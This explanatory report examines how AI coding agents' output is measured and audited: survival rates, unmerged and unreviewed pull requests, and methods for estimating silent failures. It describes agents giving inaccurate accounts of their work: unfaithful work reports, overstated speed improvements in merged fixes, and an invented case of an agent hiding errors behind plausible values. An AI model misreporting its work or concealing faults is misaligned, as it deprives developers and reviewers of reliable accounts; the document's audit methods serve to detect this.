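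Suppose the agent writes 50 lines for the export and later replaces 10 of them with 10 new ones. It has produced 60 lines, of which 50 remain. If the developer deletes 20 and commits the other 30, coding efficiency is 30 ÷ 60, or 50 percent, and the survival rate is 30 ÷ 50, or 60 percent.

The widely quoted figures of 44 and 59.4 percent both measure coding efficiency, although the researchers describe them as the share of agent-produced code that "survives".

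| | First release, April 2026 | Second release, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding efficiency | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Code survival rate | 50.3% | 65.4% |
| Claude Code turns with pushback | 39% | 45.7% |

Coding efficiency rose by 15 percentage points, and the survival rate rose by about as much. The gain in efficiency therefore came mostly from developers keeping more of what the agent left them, and at most a small part came from the agent rewriting less of its own code.

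Both releases use the same headline measure, but the second sample is about three times as large and relies less on Claude Code. A shift towards vibe coding can't explain the whole rise. Vibe-coded sessions in the first release had an efficiency of 59.0 percent, so the figure would have stayed below 59.4 percent even if every session had been vibe-coded. Better agents, different projects and less demanding developers could all have contributed. Comparing only the projects that appear in both releases would help separate these explanations.

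Pushback became more common between the releases, but developers also kept more of the code. Both happen when a developer corrects the agent until the result is right, objecting many times but discarding little code at the end.

Code can also be useful without surviving. If the developer moves the agent's function to another file and rewrites it there, the comparison treats the original lines as deleted. A short script that the agent wrote to find a bug, and that the developer removed afterwards, would also count as deleted. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that matching lines may underestimate the value of the agent's work.

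Code that survives isn't necessarily good, either. The filter that misses old cancelled orders, for example, would survive in full. Developers may have kept more code in vibe-coding sessions because it was better or because they looked at it less closely, and the researchers say they can't tell which. The first release's figures also cover only the 48.6 percent of sessions that the researchers could match clearly to commits, and work that a developer abandoned entirely seldom reaches the dataset.

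### Pull requests that nobody merged

A pull request lets someone else reject the work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five agents opened in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Maintainers merged 71.48 percent of them. The rate ranged from 43.04 percent for Copilot to 82.59 percent for Codex, which opened almost two-thirds of the pull requests. Without Codex, the overall rate would be about 51 percent.

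Merge rates vary with the kind of task, but that doesn't explain the gap between agents. Maintainers merged 84 percent of documentation changes and only 55 percent of changes meant to improve performance. Even among bug fixes, they merged 82 percent of Codex's and 42 percent of Copilot's. The agents may differ in when they open a pull request. If a tool lets the developer inspect the work first, the developer can discard the worst attempts before they become pull requests, which raises the tool's merge rate.

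Ehsani and colleagues then read 600 rejected pull requests to find out why nobody had merged them.

| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful human response | 228 |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed automated builds or tests | 99 |
| Wrong or incomplete code | 34 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Other reasons | 35 |
| No longer accessible | 38 |

The most common pattern, at 38 percent, is reviewer abandonment, in which no person engaged with the pull request before it closed, often after long inactivity or through an automatic rule. The agent may have finished its session normally and written correct code. These cases don't belong in a count of abandoned sessions, because the reviewer, not the agent, gave up or never started. They also provide no evidence that the code was wrong, since nobody reviewed it.

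Some of the duplicates were also useful. A maintainer closed one pull request because another had gathered all the related changes together, so the agent's work may have reached the project through that one. Reviewers identified wrong or incomplete code as the main reason for rejection in only 34 cases, about 6 percent of those the researchers could still read. This is a poor estimate of how often rejected code was faulty, since nobody had examined the largest group and real faults will have caused some of the failed builds.

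Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, studied 8,106 bug-fixing pull requests and sorted 326 of the rejected ones into 12 reasons for failure. They used the same dataset as Ehsani and colleagues, whose sample also contains exactly 8,106 fixes. Their study is therefore a closer look at part of that sample and doesn't independently confirm Ehsani and colleagues' findings.

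Researchers could use AgentLogs to see what the agent did before a pull request was rejected, but Richards and colleagues describe the data without reporting merge or failure rates. The dataset has about 87 pull requests for every 100 tasks. This gap does not measure failures, since some tasks may not have needed a pull request and GitHub did not return every record.

The logs do show that developers often return to the agent after its first attempt. Pull request comments and reviews that mention the agent started 42 percent of its sessions. Like pushback, these requests range from serious complaints to routine work. On one task in Microsoft's code editor, a developer asked Copilot to address a review comment and then to resolve the resulting conflicts.

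### Merges without a second reader

A merge shows only that someone with permission to merge, or an automatic rule, accepted the change. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 merged agent pull requests from May and June 2026 and found no human reviewer other than the author on 44.3 percent of them.

| Agent | Merged, Ehsani and colleagues | Merged, Amplifying | Merged requests with a human reviewer, Amplifying |
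|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 59.04% | 91.5% | 33.3% |
| Codex | 82.59% | 87.1% | 38.7% |
| Copilot | 43.04% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Cursor | 65.22% | 66.4% | 87.5% |
| Devin | 53.76% | 61.3% | 41.7% |

Claude Code has the highest merge rate in Amplifying's data and the lowest rate of human review. A developer who reads the agent's code and merges it from their own account leaves no formal review, so these figures don't establish Amplifying's warning that the agent merges its own work. The review figures also cover at most a few dozen pull requests per agent. But the two sets of merge rates differ enough, particularly for Claude Code and Copilot, to show that an agent's merge rate depends heavily on which projects and months a study covers.

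Larger samples also contain many unreviewed changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by a human and an AI together close without an explicit review. Among these pull requests, contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. In projects written by humans alone, the pattern was reversed.

The lack of review may have more to do with the contributors than with their use of agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in the public projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap. The rate fell below 30 percent for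 "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. But contributors in this category already got less review than others in early 2024, when their rate was about 50 percent and the study had not yet detected any AI-written pull requests.

### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence that agents' work holds up after a merge comes from a software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 they had opened in early 2025. By then, the company attributed about 90 percent of its pull requests to AI.

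Some of that increase happened across the whole company in the same months, whatever tools people used. When He and colleagues compared developers with their co-workers in the same month, they estimated that using AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pull requests.

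The share of the company's pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly, when it should have risen if agents had been filling the project with bad code. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. These findings are evidence against the idea that most agent output is waste, but the company gave its developers unlimited access to commercial AI tools, and the researchers consider it an unusually favourable case.

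The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, but this means the unmerged share grew from 9 to 15 percent. Because output also doubled, there were roughly seven unmerged pull requests per developer each month, up from two, although some of the latest may still have been open when the data ended.

Human review also became less common while the merge rate held steady. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent of pull requests. A steady merge rate therefore no longer implies that as many people looked at the code.

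Reversals are also a narrow measure, because someone has to notice a fault and undo the change instead of repairing it. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code, and they claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, each developer's bug fixes had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's bug reports, they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or ones the agents had introduced.

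## Estimating silent failure among sessions that were not abandoned

Reversals, follow-up fixes and abandoned sessions show up in the records because somebody noticed a problem. An unnoticed silent failure looks the same in the records as good work. Estimating how many there are requires checking a sample of the work that developers kept.

### Kept or abandoned, right or wrong

| | Result right | Result wrong |
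|---|---|---|
| Kept | Successful work | Undetected silent failure, unless the agent admitted the fault |
| Abandoned | Good work thrown away | A failure, usually one the developer noticed |

An abandonment rate is the share of sessions in the bottom row of this table. A developer who notices a silent failure may abandon the session, but the failures that developers don't notice are all in the top row. If developers abandon 100 of 1,000 sessions, anywhere from 0 to 900 of the remaining sessions could contain an undetected failure.

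The two numbers can also move in opposite directions, as in this invented example with 1,000 sessions in each row:

| | Abandoned | Kept and right | Kept and wrong | Share of kept sessions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 720 | 180 | 20% |
| The agent starts hiding errors | 50 | 720 | 230 | 24% |
| Developers start checking more | 180 | 720 | 100 | 12% |

In the second row, an update has made the agent return plausible values where it used to crash. Fifty sessions that developers would have abandoned now end in wrong results that look fine. Abandonment halves, although the agent produces no more correct work than before. In the third row, the agent is the same as at the start, but developers compare its output with the old version and discard 80 wrong results they would otherwise have kept. Abandonment nearly doubles because developers catch more wrong results.

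### How to audit kept sessions

1. **Define a session and its endings.** A session might count as kept if the developer committed, merged or otherwise used the result, and as abandoned if they gave up without one. Paused sessions need a category of their own. If developers often restart, it makes more sense to group all the sessions that belong to one task.
2. **Draw kept sessions at random.** Choosing the suspicious ones would inflate the rate. The auditors should also record what drops out of the sample. Of the 500 sessions in the sample for *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, 33 had no report to assess, 16 had reports outside the study's scope, and 16 had reports whose scope Yang and colleagues could not settle.
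3. **Write down what the developer wanted before opening the result.** The evidence is in the request, the later messages and any linked bug report, and the developer may be available to ask. An auditor who has already seen infinite scroll is more likely to accept it as a reading of "pagination".
4. **Check the result by independent means.** For the export, that could be the bookkeeper's total or a comparison with the old file. The auditor should also note whether the agent disclosed the fault.
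5. **Record the severity.** A wrong column heading and a wrong tax figure both count as one failure in the overall rate, so it helps to report serious failures separately.
6. **Compute the rate and an interval around it.**

### What 18 failures in 90 sessions would show

Suppose a company's developers abandoned 100 of 1,000 sessions and kept the other 900. Auditors check a random sample of 90 kept sessions and find that 18 depart from the request without any warning from the agent. That is 20 percent, which suggests about 180 silent failures among the 900.

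A different random sample would have given a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval shows how far off the estimate could plausibly be. If *p* is the share of failures in the sample, *n* is the number of sessions audited, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, then:

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.20 and *n* = 90, the interval is centered at 0.212 and extends 0.082 on each side. The true share is therefore plausibly between 13 and 29 percent, or 117 to 265 of the 900 sessions.

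A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is more common but works badly for small samples and rare failures. *Confidence intervals*, part of a handbook from the American standards institute NIST, notes that the formula's lower limit can be negative. Its interval also shrinks to a single point when every outcome is the same, which is why *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson intervals for testing agents that operate computers. If the auditors had found no failures in 90 sessions, the simpler formula would put the true rate at exactly zero. The Wilson interval would run from 0 to about 4 percent, or up to about 37 failures among the 900.

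The formula assumes a very large population, but these auditors have checked a tenth of theirs. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (O'Neill, 2021) adjusts for this by replacing *n* with *n*(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *n*), where *N* is the population size. With this adjustment, the 90 sessions count as 99.9, and the interval narrows slightly, to between 120 and 260 sessions.

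The estimate is much less precise for serious failures. If 2 of the 18 were serious, the best estimate would be 20 serious failures among the 900, but the uncorrected interval would run from about 6 to 70. That interval may be too wide for the company to decide whether it needs more reviewers.

The interval also accounts only for random sampling error. It doesn't allow for mistakes by the auditors, and it treats sessions as independent. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns tend to recur from one session to the next in the same project, so if many of the 90 sessions come from a few projects, the interval is too narrow.

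### Correcting a count made by a detector

Checking sessions by hand is slow, so a company might have a model look for failures in all 900. The share it flags will be wrong in two ways, because the model misses some failures and raises some false alarms. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound work that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share is then:

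flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use it and what can go wrong.

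FaithDetector, the model-based checker of agents' reports, had a sensitivity of 0.870 and a specificity of 0.978. If it flags 20 percent of claims, the corrected share of unfaithful claims is 0.178 ÷ 0.848, or about 21 percent. The correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out at this rate. Among 100 claims of which 21 are unfaithful, the detector would catch about 18, miss about 3, and wrongly flag about 2 of the others.

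False alarms and missed failures don't cancel out when failures are rare. If the detector flags 3 percent of claims, the corrected share is only 0.9 percent, because most of the flags are false alarms. If it flags 2 percent, the corrected share is negative, because false alarms alone should account for about 2.2 percent. A negative share means that chance played a part or that the accuracy figures don't fit the data.

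FaithDetector's figures are for single claims and may not apply to whole sessions. Reports in its test had about six claims on average. If false alarms occur independently across claims, a fully faithful report with six claims has about a 12 percent chance of at least one false alarm, so the specificity for whole reports would be about 0.875 instead of 0.978. If the detector flagged 20 percent of reports and its sensitivity stayed the same, the corrected share would be 10 percent, less than half the figure above.

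FaithDetector also looks for unfaithful claims, not silent failures, and no formula can correct for a detector that measures the wrong thing.

A safer approach is to run the detector on the company's own audited sessions and measure its accuracy there, but a small audit gives only a rough measure. Edwards and colleagues illustrate this with a study in East Africa in which 5.3 percent of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty arose because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without the virus.

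A detector of silent failures could modestly reduce the margin of error of the estimate from the 90 audited sessions. Suppose the detector were as accurate on those sessions as FaithDetector was on claims, and that it flagged 20 percent of all 900. The same method would then give an estimate of 21 percent, give or take about 6 points, compared with about 8 points for the hand audit alone. With a less accurate detector, there might be no improvement.

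### Published audits of accepted work

No published study has carried out this whole procedure on a random sample of kept sessions, but a few have checked work that developers accepted. The closest is *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which examined pull requests in which agents claimed to have made software faster. It identified 1,262 such fixes and reran 30 of the merged ones to test the claims.

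Eighteen of the 30 fixes met the study's criterion for delivering the claimed improvement. Of the other 12, three made the software faster but by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made it slower. The failure rate was therefore 40 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval of 25 to 58 percent. All 30 were drawn from the 37 percent of fixes that also changed a test, so this rate may not apply to the others.

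Fourteen of the 30 also changed the software's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. At least two of those 14 must be among the 18 that delivered the promised speed, so even a fix that does what it claims can have other effects. Some of these changes may be harmless, so it would be wrong to count all 14 as failures.

One merged fix shows how a claim can be accepted without anyone checking it. The agent Devin reported that it had cut a scheduling function's running time from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new performance test, another approved the change, and the first maintainer merged the fix 1.1 hours after it was opened. Nobody reported measuring the speed again, though the claim may still have been true. Across the full set of fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, acceptance depended more on the agent's track record in the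 project than on almost anything they measured about the fix itself.

Another approach is to check whether someone later has to repair the work. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days each. They looked for later bug fixes that touched the same files, then used human annotators and a language model to decide which fixes repaired the original change. About 22.9 percent of the pull requests had a possible fix, and 4.5 percent had a confirmed one. In the same projects and months, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for humans'.

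The 4.5 percent is much lower than the 40 percent of speed fixes that fell short, partly because the studies count different things. A confirmed fix requires someone to notice the fault and repair it within a month. A change that makes nothing faster may also break nothing, so nobody has a reason to return to it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues lower their figure to 4.1 percent to allow for false matches. Both figures also leave out repairs that their filters missed, such as a fix made in a different file, so the true share of faulty merges is probably higher.

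Follow-up fixes can also reflect how busy people are. At the company that doubled its output, bug fixes within a week were 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-written pull requests than after others, but new features were also 4.8 points more common. He et al. couldn't see which files each fix changed, so their result is weaker evidence about individual faults than the open-source study's.

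Automated scans cover more code, but those in the two studies below do not check whether the code does what the developer asked for. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports at least one security finding in 49 of 322 merged pull requests (15.3 percent). Of the 239 with usable output from a code-quality checker, 46 percent introduced no new issues in the files they changed. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used a similar tool to compare projects before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes.

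### Where auditors can go wrong

Developers change their minds during a session. If the shop's developer first asks the agent to delete the cancelled rows and later asks it to keep them, an auditor who reads only the first message will mark a correct result as wrong. It is fair to judge the result by what the developer last said they wanted before accepting the work. Sessions are harder to judge when the developer got something unexpected and decided they liked it. Asking the developer can settle this, but after a few months they may describe what they received instead of what they originally wanted.

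Auditors also disagree. In the study of follow-up fixes, two annotators agreed on 45 of 50 cases, and they only had to decide whether one change repaired another. At the same rate of agreement, auditors would disagree on 9 of the 90 audited sessions, and the failure rate would be ten percentage points higher if all 9 were counted as failures than if none were. Two people should therefore judge each session separately and publish how often they disagreed.

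Running the code can settle some of these disputes. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) had two families of AI models judge patches that had already passed their tests. Even when both called a patch incorrect, the study left it "undetermined" unless an input demonstrably made it fail. It left 172 patches undetermined for this reason. An audit can do the same and report a range. With 18 proven failures and 6 undetermined sessions out of 90, the rate would be between 20 and 27 percent.

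Some faults, like the export's made-up exchange rate, appear only later. In the study of follow-up fixes, half of the confirmed fixes came in the first week, but the study tracked the code for only 30 days. Besides simulating failures, auditors can recheck the same sample after six months and add any faults that have surfaced since.

Auditing time limits how many sessions a company can check. If, for illustration, each session takes 40 minutes to audit, 90 sessions take 60 hours. Auditing 360 would take 240 hours and narrow the interval from 13–29 percent to about 16–24 percent if the failure rate stayed at 20 percent. Some work can't be rerun. Qi and colleagues could run only 23 of the 30 rejected fixes they tried. By the time a large audit is finished, the company may have switched to a newer agent, so a small audit every few months is probably more useful than a large one every few years.
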